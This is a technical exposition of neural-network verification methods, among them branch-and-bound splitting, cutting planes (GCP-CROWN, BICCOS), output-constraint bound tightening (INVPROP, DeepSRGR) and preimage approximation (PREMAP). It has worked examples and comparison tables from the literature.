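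∫ from ℓ to p of (upper₁ − lower₁) + ∫ from p to u of (upper₂ − lower₂),

the total area between the lines on the two sides. Solving this anew at every split would take too long. GenBaB therefore solves it in advance for a fine grid of pairs (ℓ, u) and stores the answers in a table. During verification it looks up the nearest pair, and if the table has no valid entry, it splits in the middle.

One value can also feed several nonlinear operations. In an LSTM, for example, the cell state enters both a multiplication and a tanh, so splitting its range tightens both relaxations. In such cases, GenBaB adds up the areas for all those operations. The method helps most with strongly curved functions. On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, Shi and colleagues raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%.

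### What a cut excludes

Splitting is one way past the triangle relaxation. Another is to add a constraint that links several neurons, called a cutting plane or cut.

In the example, the triangles allow both neurons to output 1.5 at the point (1, 0). Each triangle constrains only its own neuron, but the two true outputs together satisfy

a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 + x₁

everywhere in the box. Depending on which neurons are active, the left side is 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0, and none of these exceeds 1 + x₁ in the box. Adding the triangles' upper lines gives only a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 + x₁. With the cut,

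f = 2.5 − (a₁ + a₂) ≥ 1.5 − x₁ ≥ 0.5,

which is the exact minimum. One bound computation with a single cut replaces the five that branch and bound needed. The hard part is to find such a cut in a network with thousands of neurons.

### Cuts from an integer-programming solver

Mixed integer programming (MIP) solvers have long used cuts. They describe an unstable ReLU exactly with a variable s that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

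a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ us, and a ≤ z − ℓ(1 − s).

If s may take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints are equivalent to the triangle. The false output of 1.5 in the example corresponds to s = 0.75. A cut in the usual sense removes fractional solutions like this one but keeps every solution in which each s is 0 or 1.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed how to use such cuts without a linear programming solver. Their method, GCP-CROWN, accepts any constraint of the form

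Σ (hⱼzⱼ + gⱼaⱼ + qⱼsⱼ) ≤ d,

where the sum may include neurons from any layers. As with a neuron split, each cut gets a multiplier β ≥ 0. The program adds β times (left side − d), which is never positive, to the bound on f and adjusts the coefficients layer by layer during back-substitution. In the example, any β above 0.5 and up to 1 on the cut a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ proves the property, since the bound is then −0.5 + β. The neuron splits of β-CROWN are a special case in which the constraint involves a single zⱼ.

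The cuts come from the commercial solver CPLEX, with its own branching switched off so that it only generates cuts. CPLEX runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU, and the verifier adds new cuts as they arrive. Since the solver derives the cuts from the undivided problem, they hold in every subproblem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also reversed the usual order by working on the easiest subproblems first, so that stronger cuts would be ready for the hard ones.

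On the CIFAR-10 network where β-CROWN with FSB had averaged 118 seconds, GCP-CROWN averaged 4 seconds and solved all 100 properties. Most of the difference comes from three properties on which β-CROWN timed out at 3,600 seconds each, which account for 108 seconds of its average. The average number of subproblems fell from 208,000 to about 2,600. On a deeper network that β-CROWN had already solved completely, the time fell only from 5.7 to 3.9 seconds, and the number of subproblems rose from 41 to 111.

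GCP-CROWN depends on the MIP solver finding cuts before time runs out. In later tests on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters, the solver supplied none, so GCP-CROWN did not improve on β-CROWN.

### Cuts from subproblems already proved

Those later tests are by Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), who in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* take cuts from the branch and bound search itself. Their method is called BICCOS. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs that leave neurons 1 and 3 inactive. Ordinary branch and bound discards this subproblem and learns nothing from it. BICCOS records the cut

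s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1,

which says that at least one of the two is active. In general, if a proved subproblem has a set P of neurons split to active and a set N split to inactive, the cut is

Σ over P of sⱼ − Σ over N of sⱼ ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P.

Unlike the cuts from the MIP solver, such a cut need not hold for every input. In the running example, the verifier proves the half with z₁ ≤ 0 safe, which gives the cut s₁ = 1. The input (−1, 0) is in the box but violates this cut, because it leaves the first neuron inactive. The verifier can still use the cut because it removes only inputs already proved safe, so any counterexample still satisfies it. The same reasoning justifies assuming an unsafe output.

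An unmodified cut is useless in the search that produced it, because the remaining subproblems already satisfy it. For the cut s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1, every subproblem on the other side of the first split has s₁ = 1, and the sibling of the proved subproblem has s₃ = 1. BICCOS avoids this problem in two ways.

The first is to shorten the cut. A proved subproblem may be the result of ten splits, of which only four were necessary. BICCOS scores each split by how much it raised the bound, keeps those with a positive multiplier and drops some of the lowest-scoring others. It then recomputes the bound without the dropped splits. If this still proves the subproblem, the shorter cut is valid. A cut with four splits instead of ten is also much stronger, because it rules out one in 16 combinations of neuron states rather than one in 1,024. BICCOS starts with subproblems near the top of the search tree because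 they have fewer splits.

The other way is to start several search trees that split different neurons. In the example, a second tree might split the second neuron first, and its half with z₂ ≥ 0 would have a bound of −0.5. The cut s₁ = 1 from the first tree makes the first neuron linear there, which raises the bound to 0.5 and avoids a split. After a short time, BICCOS keeps only the tree it has expanded most often.

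The shortened cuts account for most of the benefit. In the ablation by Zhou, Brix and colleagues, BICCOS with only these cuts verified more than β-CROWN on all ten sets of instances. Adding the multiple trees raised the result on two sets, lowered it on four and left four unchanged, which doesn't support the paper's claim that the trees give a significant boost. The 54.5% that the paper cites for one CIFAR-10 network comes from an automatic configuration that can also use cuts from the MIP solver. Adding only the multiple trees raised the result for that network from 52.0% to 52.5%.

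### What each method added

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reran β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS on the same seven networks, most of them trained to resist attacks. The table gives verified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed pixel change alters the label. The column for CROWN without splitting comes from Wang and colleagues. The last column gives the percentage of images that a gradient-based attack failed to break, which is an upper bound on the verified accuracy of any sound verifier.

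| Network | CROWN | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 65.0 |
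| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 63.5 |

Branch and bound with β-CROWN made by far the largest difference, 5 to 70 percentage points. The MIP solver's cuts added 3 points on average, and BICCOS added about 1.2 more. Each network has 200 test images, so one image is half a point. On five of the seven networks, BICCOS gained at most two images over GCP-CROWN. On CNN-B-Adv, 14% of the images remain undecided.

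BICCOS did worse in this rerun than in its original publication, although the two papers share several authors. On CNN-B-Adv it reached 51.0% instead of 54.5%. On the large networks, its lead over β-CROWN shrank from six instances to two for CIFAR-100 and from five to three for Tiny ImageNet.

### Intermediate bounds that stay fixed

When the verifier halved the range of x₁ in the running example, it also recomputed the ranges of z₁ and z₂, which was easy because both neurons are in the first layer. If it had kept the original limits of −2 and 2, the bound would have remained 0.5 − x₁ in every subproblem. The bound for any piece containing x₁ = 1 would then have stayed at −0.5, however small the piece, so no number of input splits would have proved the property.

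Neuron splits don't get stuck in this way, since each one removes a relaxation completely. But the unsplit neurons keep relaxations designed for the whole input region, even if the subproblem covers only a small part of it. The verifier then needs more splits to make up for the loose bounds.

β-CROWN can in principle tighten the intermediate bounds in each subproblem, by treating every inner neuron as an output with its own slopes and multipliers. For L layers of d neurons this takes on the order of L²d² variables, and Wang and colleagues reduced the number to order L²d by sharing them among the neurons of a layer. According to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, this is still too expensive in practice, because inner neurons usually outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude. Existing implementations therefore compute the intermediate bounds once, typically with α-CROWN, and then optimise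 only the bound on the final output.

For a network with inner layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues say a new pass through all layers takes about 10 seconds per subproblem (their method avoids the full pass). At that rate, a verifier could process about 20 subproblems within a 200-second limit. On CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN processed an average of about 18,000 subproblems for each image that it could prove only by splitting.

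## Using output constraints to tighten the inner layers

Kotha and colleagues tighten the intermediate bounds by assuming that the output is unsafe. Their method, INVPROP ("inverse propagation"), looks for the smallest value a neuron can receive at a counterexample, whereas CROWN looks for the smallest value across all inputs in the region.

For a neuron with input z, the task is

minimise z over all x in X with Hf(x) + d ≤ 0,

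where the inequalities Hy + d ≤ 0 describe the unsafe set. CROWN can minimise over a box, but it has no way to impose a condition on the output, which the network computes only after this neuron. INVPROP therefore moves the condition into the objective, much as β-CROWN does with a split. It takes one multiplier γ ≥ 0 for each inequality. Every counterexample then satisfies

z ≥ z + γ·(Hf(x) + d),

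because the added term is zero or negative there. The right-hand side carries no condition any more, so CROWN can bound it from below over the whole box. Whatever it finds is a valid lower bound on z at every counterexample.

### The running example without a split

In the running example, a counterexample is an input with f ≤ 0, and CROWN has already shown that f ≥ 0.5 − x₁. At any counterexample, then,

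z₁ ≥ z₁ + γf ≥ x₁ + x₂ + γ(0.5 − x₁).

With γ = 0, the minimum over the box is −2, as before. Increasing γ shrinks the coefficient of x₁ until it reaches zero at γ = 1, leaving x₂ + 0.5, which is at least −0.5. Larger values of γ give a worse bound (−1 at γ = 2), so γ = 1 is best. By symmetry, z₂ is also at least −0.5. The upper limits stay at 2 because the bounds so far don't rule out a counterexample at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1).

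The higher lower limits change the upper line of each relaxation from z/2 + 1 to 0.8z + 0.4. A second pass from the output then gives

f ≥ 2.5 − (0.8z₁ + 0.4) − (0.8z₂ + 0.4) = 1.7 − 1.6x₁ ≥ 0.1.

So f would be at least 0.1 at any counterexample, but a counterexample has f ≤ 0 by definition. Therefore no counterexample exists, and the verifier has proved the property without a split.

Branch and bound reached the same function, 1.7 − 1.6x₁, for the piece with x₁ between 0.5 and 1, after two splits. The first CROWN bound, 0.5 − x₁, already restricts any counterexample to that piece. On this small network, the new method takes six bound computations (f twice, and a lower and an upper limit for each neuron), compared with five for branch and bound. It could save computation in larger networks, where the same tightened neurons may replace many splits.

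### The recursion

For a network with L layers, the method first folds H and d into the last layer, so that the network's outputs are the left-hand sides of the inequalities. The quantity to bound can be any weighted sum of the inputs and the inner neurons,

c₀·x + c₁·z₁ + … + c_{L−1}·z_{L−1},

where zᵢ now stands for all the neuron inputs of layer i together. To get the lower limit of one neuron, the program sets that neuron's coefficient to 1 and all the others to 0. For the upper limit it sets the coefficient to −1 and flips the sign of the result.

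Let pᵢ be the coefficients of zᵢ during back-substitution, and qᵢ those of the layer's outputs aᵢ. The recursion starts with p_L = γ and runs from layer L − 1 down to layer 1:

qᵢ = pᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁, and pᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ + sᵢⱼqᵢⱼ for each neuron j.

Here sᵢⱼ is the slope of the line that replaces the neuron:

| Neuron | Slope s |
|---|---|
| Active | 1 |
| Inactive | 0 |
| Unstable, q ≥ 0 | α, any value between 0 and 1 |
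| Unstable, q < 0 | u/(u − ℓ) |

At the inputs, the coefficients are r = c₀ + p₁W₁, and the bound is

g(α, γ) = Σ min(rₖℓₖ, rₖuₖ) + Σ pᵢ·bᵢ − Σ qᵢⱼuᵢⱼℓᵢⱼ/(uᵢⱼ − ℓᵢⱼ).

The first sum runs over the inputs, with ℓₖ and uₖ the limits of input k. The second runs over all L layers. The third covers only the unstable neurons with q < 0 and collects the constant terms of their upper lines. (Kotha and colleagues write the coefficients with the opposite sign.)

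For the lower limit of the first neuron in the running example, with γ = 1, the recursion gives q = (−1, −1). Both slopes are ½, so p = (1 − ½, −½) = (½, −½) and r = (0, 1). The three sums are −1, 2.5 and −2, which add up to −0.5 again.

This is ordinary back-substitution except for the starting value and the extra terms c. With γ = 0, all coefficients in the layers after the neuron are zero, so the recursion in effect begins at the neuron and gives the α-CROWN bound. The bound with the best γ is therefore at least as tight as the α-CROWN bound computed with the same intermediate bounds.

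Kotha and colleagues derive the formula as the dual of a linear program made up of the triangle relaxation and the output constraint. With the best α and γ, the bound equals the optimum of that program, and any other permitted values give a weaker but still valid bound. If no point of the relaxation satisfies the output constraint, the bound can rise without limit, which is enough to prove the property.

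A slightly larger network can compute the sum z + γf by using a shortcut to carry z past the later layers and add it at the end. Tools such as auto_LiRPA already handle shortcuts, so they can compute INVPROP bounds without a new propagation method. The auto_LiRPA changelog mirrored on Ecosyste.ms lists INVPROP as a feature in March 2024.

### Why one pass no longer suffices

CROWN can finish the intermediate bounds in a single sweep from the first layer to the last, because each layer's bounds depend only on earlier layers. An output constraint breaks this order. The new limit for a neuron depends on the relaxations of its own layer and of all the layers between it and the output, and these in turn depend on the bounds of earlier layers. A tighter bound anywhere in the network can make a tighter bound possible anywhere else. INVPROP therefore works in rounds:

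1. Compute initial bounds for every neuron with a cheap forward method.
2. Go from the last hidden layer back to the inputs. In each layer, improve the lower and upper limits of all neurons by gradient ascent on α and γ, with separate values for every limit.
3. Repeat step 2 as long as the bounds of interest keep improving.

A toy network from Kotha and colleagues shows why the rounds matter. It has one input x between −2 and 2 and the output

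y = max(0, x) + max(0, x + 1),

and the output constraint is 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.02. If x is negative, y is below 1. If x is positive, y is 2x + 1. The first neuron, which receives x itself, can therefore only receive values from 0 to 0.01. The input region alone gives the range −2 to 2, and the output constraint alone says only that x is at most 1.02.

With the best slopes and multipliers, the first round of INVPROP gives the exact upper limit of 0.01, but it raises the lower limit only from −2 to −1.2 because the upper lines are still based on the original wide ranges. The second round uses lines based on the new ranges and raises the lower limit to −0.014. The third raises it to −0.004, and later rounds bring it closer to 0. On a control problem with a deeper network, Kotha and colleagues found that repeated rounds narrowed the ranges in one layer by two orders of magnitude.

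### Bounds that are false elsewhere

The limit z₁ ≥ −0.5 is false for most of the lower-left part of the box. At (−1, −1), for example, z₁ is −2. The final bound on f is also false at some inputs. At (−1, 0), the bound is f ≥ 3.3, but f is 2.5. Neither error invalidates the verification, because both inputs are safe and the bounds only have to hold at counterexamples.

If the verifier reuses such bounds for another property, it can wrongly declare that property proved. INVPROP can also tighten the input bounds, and in the running example it finds that x₁ is at least 0.5 at every counterexample. If the verifier kept this bound while checking whether f is below 2 on the whole box, then with both slopes at 1 it would compute f ≤ 2.5 − 2x₁ ≤ 1.5 and declare the property proved, even though f is 2.5 at (0, 0).

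A verifier can reuse ordinary intermediate bounds for all properties of a network on the same input region. Bounds tightened with an output constraint are valid only for one unsafe set, so the verifier must recompute them for each new set. It can reuse them in subproblems of the same property, because a counterexample in a subproblem is also a counterexample in the full region.

### No direct gain at the output

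It may seem simpler to apply the multiplier to f itself and skip the inner layers. At a counterexample,

f ≥ f + γf = (1 + γ)f ≥ (1 + γ)(0.5 − x₁),

and the minimum over the box is −0.5(1 + γ). The best choice is γ = 0, which gives the old bound of −0.5.

When a property's unsafe set is a single inequality, using it as an output constraint can help only by tightening the inner layers' bounds or shrinking the input box. In the example, f reaches its minimum of −0.5 at (1, 0), where the relaxation incorrectly has both neurons output 1.5. The constraint f ≤ 0 doesn't exclude this point, because −0.5 satisfies it. If the minimum were above 0, the constraint would exclude every point, but the verifier would already have proved the property without it.

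According to its *Bound Options* page, auto_LiRPA optimises only the last layer's bounds by default. Assuming a single inequality would not help a verifier that never recomputes its inner bounds.

### Conjunctions and disjunctions

Several inequalities that must hold together can help even at the output. Give the example network a second output that mirrors the first,

f′ = 2.5 − max(0, −z₁) − max(0, −z₂).

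CROWN's bound for it is f′ ≥ 0.5 + x₁. Suppose that an input is unsafe only if both f ≤ 0 and f′ ≤ 0. With both multipliers at 1, the verifier adds the two bounds:

f + f′ ≥ (0.5 − x₁) + (0.5 + x₁) = 1.

The sum would have to be 0 or less at a counterexample, so none exists. The proof uses the original intermediate bounds and needs no second round.

Now suppose that either inequality alone makes an input unsafe. The first bounds restrict any counterexample to x₁ ≥ 0.5 or x₁ ≤ −0.5. Across these two regions, z₁ can still take every value from −2 to 2, so assuming only that at least one inequality holds tightens no bounds. The verifier has to do two separate proofs, one assuming f ≤ 0 and the other assuming f′ ≤ 0. Each proof succeeds in its second pass, but each needs its own set of inner bounds, whereas plain CROWN needs only one set for both.

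Adding a layer that computes a maximum can also turn a disjunction into a single inequality, since max(p, q) = max(0, p − q) + q. An image of a 7 is then unsafe if the largest of the other nine scores is at least y₇. Kotha and colleagues do this for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The added layer gives the verifier more ReLUs to relax, and the bounds must still cover all the rival classes at once. In the example with f and f′, z₁ would keep its full range.

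### An earlier method with a linear-programming solver

*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) tightened inner bounds this way before INVPROP did, using a linear-programming solver. Its tool, DeepSRGR, first runs DeepPoly, a forward method that draws the same lines around a ReLU as CROWN does. If this fails to prove robustness, DeepSRGR takes the rival labels one at a time. For each rival, it adds the corresponding inequality to the linear constraints, uses the solver to find the smallest and largest value of every input and every unstable neuron, and runs DeepPoly again with the new limits.

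Their worked example is close to the running example here. Two inputs range from −1 to 1, and the outputs are

y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 2.5).

The property to prove is y₂ > y₁. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.5 on y₂ − y₁, and only the first neuron is unstable. Adding the constraint y₂ ≤ y₁ and solving six linear programs (two for each input and two for the neuron) shrinks the range of x₁ − x₂ from [−2, 2] to [−⅓, 1]. Running DeepPoly again then raises the lower bound to 0.25, which proves the property.

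Six linear programs can be solved quickly, but the number needed grows with the network. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in Yang and colleagues' tests, a network with six layers of 200 neurons had about 700 unstable neurons. One round against one rival label would then take nearly 3,000 linear programs.

DeepSRGR recovers some of this effort by reusing what it proves about each rival it eliminates. Once it has shown that an image of a 7 can't become a 3, it adds y₇ ≥ y₃ as a constraint when checking the other digits. It therefore starts with the rivals that look easiest to eliminate. The 2020 version also replaces "the rival scores at least as high" with "the two scores are equal". This is valid because the original image has the correct label and the scores change continuously, so the correct label must tie for the highest score somewhere between that image and any counterexample. The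 conference version leaves this step out but reports the same counts and times, so it is unclear how much the step contributed.

A further round can also loosen the relaxation in places. DeepPoly's rule sets the slope of the lower line to 1 for a neuron with the range −2 to 3, but to 0 if the range narrows to −2 to 1. The upper line improves, but the new lower line allows an output of 0 at an input of 1, which the old line excluded. Optimising the slopes removes this problem because the old slope remains valid after the range narrows.

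*Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) takes a related approach to graph neural networks that assign computing jobs. Its method alternates forward and backward passes. The backward pass starts from the negated property, and the next forward pass uses the result to tighten the bounds at every layer. Kotha and colleagues say that this method also relies on a linear-programming solver.

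### Results on digit classifiers

Yang and colleagues tested DeepSRGR on four MNIST networks with 50 images each, and chose an input box size that would make the proofs hard. Kotha and colleagues later ran α,β-CROWN on the same problems, with and without INVPROP. They allowed five minutes per image and applied the output constraint to all layers except the inputs. The table gives the number of images proved robust and the average time in seconds.

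| Network | DeepPoly | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 | 14 | 35 (781 s) | 45 (7.4 s) | 45 (6.4 s) |
| 6 layers of 100 | 19 | 31 (1,689 s) | 38 (6.7 s) | 39 (8.7 s) |
| 6 layers of 200 | 14 | 25 (6,178 s) | 29 (5.4 s) | 30 (1.0 s) |
| 9 layers of 200 | 25 | 36 (8,960 s) | 37 (3.2 s) | 40 (1.9 s) |
| All four | 72 | 127 | 149 | 154 |

For the network with six layers of 200 neurons each, Kotha and colleagues report 31 proofs for DeepSRGR, which would make it the best of the tools on that network. The original 2020 paper and the conference version of *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* both give 25. This looks like a copying error, because 31 is the count for the network one row above. The table here uses 25.

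INVPROP added five proofs to the 149 that α,β-CROWN produced without it. Three of the five were for the deepest network and none were for the shallowest. The tool, machine and time limit were the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the output constraint reasonably well.

The average times are harder to interpret because they probably exclude images on which the tool timed out, given how far they are below the five-minute limit. If so, a newly proved image can raise the average even if all the others got faster. For the network with six layers of 100 neurons, one extra proof that took about 85 seconds would explain the increase from 6.7 to 8.7 seconds.

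The gap between DeepSRGR and α,β-CROWN is much larger, partly because DeepSRGR ran on a server without a GPU and did no splitting in these tests. It also stopped after five rounds per rival, though more rounds would hardly have helped. Of the 15 images it failed to prove for the smallest network, it proved two when allowed 20 rounds and no others when allowed 50.

DeepSRGR proved 55 more images than DeepPoly, which it builds on. Some of that gain comes from its solver, which uses the full triangle relaxation where DeepPoly uses a single lower line. Even so, the gain is much larger than the five images INVPROP added over α,β-CROWN, probably because α,β-CROWN, with optimised slopes and splitting, could already prove most of the images that an output constraint makes easier to prove.

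### Results on an object detector

The other robustness test used the object detection network whose unsafe set is a conjunction. This network is a small version of YOLO with 167,000 neurons, five residual layers and 8,112 inputs (a color image of 52 by 52 pixels).

α,β-CROWN proved 348 of the 464 instances in less than four seconds each, without tightening any intermediate bounds. Kotha and colleagues excluded these and compared α,β-CROWN with and without INVPROP on the other 116. Plain α,β-CROWN proved 48 and timed out after five minutes on the other 68. Adding INVPROP raised the number proved to 54 and made nearly all the proofs faster.

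Six more proofs out of 116 is a modest gain, but INVPROP tightened only the last two intermediate layers. The number of proofs rose by about 13%, compared with 3% on the digit classifiers. This fits the argument that conjunctions help more, but it is weak evidence because the networks also differ in size and architecture, and the YOLO figure leaves out the easy instances.

### What the extra rounds cost

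Kotha and colleagues restricted the YOLO run to two layers to limit computing time. They say that refining all the intermediate bounds with INVPROP takes time quadratic in network depth, whereas forward verification takes linear time. The linear figure applies when a verifier keeps its inner bounds fixed and refines only the output. If CROWN computes bounds for every layer, it already takes quadratic time, as Zhang and colleagues' count showed.

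INVPROP's disadvantage is that it repeats this computation at every gradient step of every round. Each computation also starts at the output instead of at the neuron's own layer, so it passes through roughly twice as many layers. If the unsafe set is a disjunction, INVPROP repeats the whole procedure for each case.

Applying the constraint only near the output, as in the YOLO run, reduces computation because there are fewer neurons to refine. Fewer relaxations also lie between those neurons and the output, so the constraint loses less of its effect as it is propagated backward. The early layers keep their ordinary bounds.

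*Clip-and-Verify* saves more work by reusing a linear bound that the verifier has already computed. When CROWN bounds the output of a subproblem, it obtains a linear lower bound in terms of the inputs, f ≥ a·x + c. If the minimum of this lower bound is not above 0, a verifier normally discards the bound and splits again. In their slides, Zhou and colleagues note that every counterexample must satisfy a·x + c ≤ 0, so the verifier can use the discarded bound as a constraint on the inputs.

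Zhou and colleagues use such constraints, along with those from neuron splits, to shrink the input box and tighten the inner bounds in every subproblem without another full pass through the network. In the running example, the first CROWN bound gives 0.5 − x₁ ≤ 0, which shrinks the box to x₁ ≥ 0.5. The limits z₁ ≥ −0.5 and z₂ ≥ −0.5 follow from the smaller box, and the next bound on f is again 1.7 − 1.6x₁.

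In a deep network, *Clip-and-Verify* and INVPROP can give different bounds. *Clip-and-Verify* reuses the linear function that the verifier computed to bound the output, without changing its slopes. INVPROP can choose new slopes for every neuron it tightens, so its best bounds are at least as tight, but it needs many more passes to find them.

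## Computing the inputs that lead to a given output

INVPROP and *Clip-and-Verify* narrow down where counterexamples can be, so far only to help prove that there are none. If a property is false, the narrowed region is useful in itself, because it shows where the network can fail. The preimage of a set of outputs, whether or not they are unsafe, is the set of all inputs that lead to them. For a network that steers a car, the preimage of "turn left" is the set of positions in which the car turns left.

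The exact preimage under a ReLU network can consist of one polytope for every combination of neuron states that occurs. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that computing the exact preimage is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem, whereas ordinary verification only has to determine whether one solution exists. Practical methods therefore approximate the preimage.

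### Inner and outer approximations

An outer approximation contains every input that leads to the output set and possibly others, while an inner approximation contains only inputs that lead to the output set but may miss some.

| | If the outputs are unsafe | If the outputs are desired |
|---|---|---|
| Outer approximation | Every input outside it is safe | Every input outside it fails |
| Inner approximation | Every input inside it is a counterexample | Every input inside it succeeds |

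In the running example, no input gives f ≤ 0, so take the outputs f ≤ 1. Their preimage is the strip x₁ ≥ 0.75 plus two small triangles to its left, at the top and bottom of the box, where x₁ + |x₂| ≥ 1.5. The preimage covers 0.5625 of the box's total area of 4.

CROWN's lower and upper bounds on f each give an approximation of the preimage. The lower bound is 0.5 − x₁, so every input with f ≤ 1 has x₁ ≥ −0.5. This outer approximation has area 3. With both slopes at 1, the upper bound is 2.5 − 2x₁, so every input with x₁ ≥ 0.75 has f ≤ 1. This inner approximation has area 0.5 and covers 89% of the preimage.

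The areas also bound how often the network produces these outputs. Here f ≤ 1 holds on at least 12.5% and at most 75% of the box (the true figure is 14%). To prove a claim like "at least 90% of these inputs get the right answer", a verifier needs an inner approximation, since an outer one can only refute the claim.

### Enclosing the preimage in half-spaces

INVPROP builds an outer approximation one flat side at a time. It picks a direction c and looks for the

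minimum of c·x over all x in X with Hf(x) + d ≤ 0.

Any lower bound b on this minimum gives a half-space, c·x ≥ b, that contains the preimage. Bounding c·x has the same form as bounding an inner neuron, so the γ multipliers handle the output constraint in the same way. The inner bounds don't depend on c, so the program tightens them once and reuses them for every direction c. The intersection of the half-spaces is the outer approximation of the preimage.

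For the direction of x₁ in the example, the first pass gives x₁ ≥ −0.5. This raises the lower limits of z₁ and z₂ from −2 to −1.5, and the next pass gives x₁ ≥ −0.1875. In general, a round that starts from x₁ ≥ t ends at

x₁ ≥ 0.125 + 0.625t,

so the rounds converge to x₁ ≥ ⅓. The true minimum is 0.5, and the remaining gap comes from the triangle relaxation.

Even with the true minimum in every direction, the enclosure would be larger than the preimage. The points (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) are in the preimage, but (0.5, 0), halfway between them, is not. An intersection of half-spaces is convex, so it has to include that point. The smallest convex set around this preimage is the strip x₁ ≥ 0.5, which is 1.78 times as large as the preimage. Splitting the box at x₂ = 0 and separately enclosing the part of the preimage in each half lowers the best possible ratio to 1.33, because the union of two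 convex sets doesn't have to be convex.

### Backward reachability

When a network controls a system, the states that lead to a collision one step later are the preimage of the obstacle. Computing preimages for successively earlier steps is called backward reachability analysis. Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a double integrator, a simple model of an object with a position and a velocity, where the network chooses the acceleration u. In each step, the position changes by the velocity plus u/2, and the velocity changes by u. The obstacle covers positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25.

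To go ten steps back, they chained ten copies of the controller and the motion equations into one network of 21 layers. The output set is always the obstacle itself, because using the previous step's approximation as the next target, though simpler, would let errors add up. They compared INVPROP with ReBreach-LP, an earlier method based on linear programming. Their second test used a model of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) with three position and three velocity coordinates. INVPROP computed a box around the dangerous positions, which takes six half-spaces.

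| Test | Method | Size of the outer approximation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | ReBreach-LP, with input splits | 4,021 times the preimage | 42.9 s |
| Double integrator | INVPROP, no splits | 1.46 times the preimage | 17.9 s |
| Quadrotor | ReBreach-LP, no partitions | Volume 64 | 11.8 s |
| Quadrotor | ReBreach-LP, 15,625 partitions | Volume 0.064 | 662.2 s |
| Quadrotor | INVPROP, no splits | Volume 0.0000249 | 213.8 s |

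On the double integrator, the improvement seems to come mainly from the repeated rounds. INVPROP's approximation shrank by four orders of magnitude over those rounds, so it was about as loose as ReBreach-LP's at the start.

The paper's text and table disagree on the quadrotor results. According to the text, INVPROP's box is 257 times smaller and the method is 3.29 times faster, but in the table the volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570 and the times by a factor of 3.1. The tenfold difference in volume looks like a misplaced decimal point, which could be in either the text or the table. With either set of figures, INVPROP is faster and its box is far smaller. The paper gives no true volume for this test, so it is unclear how close INVPROP's box is to the smallest possible one.

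Kotha and colleagues left out DRIP, a successor to ReBreach-LP, because its implementation was numerically unstable over ten steps. They report that INVPROP did better than DRIP in preliminary experiments.

### A detector of unfamiliar inputs

The third experiment used a small classifier with two inputs and three scores, one for each of two classes and one for "unfamiliar". It looked for the inputs that the network treats as familiar, meaning that one of the two class scores is higher than the third. The network is certain to flag any input outside an outer approximation of this set as unfamiliar. Kotha and colleagues built the approximation from 40 half-spaces, each rotated by 9° from the last, and compared INVPROP with a MIP solver that finds the exact minimum in each direction.

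| Method | Size relative to the preimage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MIP solver | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP, input box split in four | 1.14 | 12.0 s |

INVPROP enclosed the preimage more tightly than an exact solver did because the preimage isn't convex and INVPROP split the problem into four pieces. The solver found the best 40 half-spaces around the whole set, but the region they enclosed was still 47% too large. With the same four pieces, the solver would have done at least as well as INVPROP, but it had already taken 26 minutes without them.

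### PREMAP

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe PREMAP, which is built around splitting, as the first framework to compute both inner and outer approximations efficiently. It runs CROWN on the whole box and turns each linear bound into a half-space, as in the example above. The upper and lower bounds again give one approximation of each kind. The program then finds the piece where the approximation and the preimage differ most in volume, splits it in two and repeats. The result is a union of non-overlapping polytopes that is valid whenever the program stops.

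A robustness verifier picks the slopes α that give the best bound at the worst point. This can be the wrong choice for a preimage. In the example, slopes of 0 give the best upper bound on f, 2.5, but a constant bound of 2.5 never shows that f ≤ 1, so the inner approximation is empty. Slopes of 1 give a worse maximum, 4.5, and cover 89% of the preimage. PREMAP therefore chooses the slopes that maximise an estimate of the inner approximation's volume. If the polytope consists of the points where the linear functions g₁ to g_K are all at least 0, and x₁ to x_N are now random points in a piece of volume v, the estimate is

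(v/N) Σⱼ σ(minᵢ gᵢ(xⱼ)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it provides a gradient, which counting the points inside the polytope would not. The random points only guide the search, and CROWN's bounds still guarantee that the polytopes lie inside the preimage.

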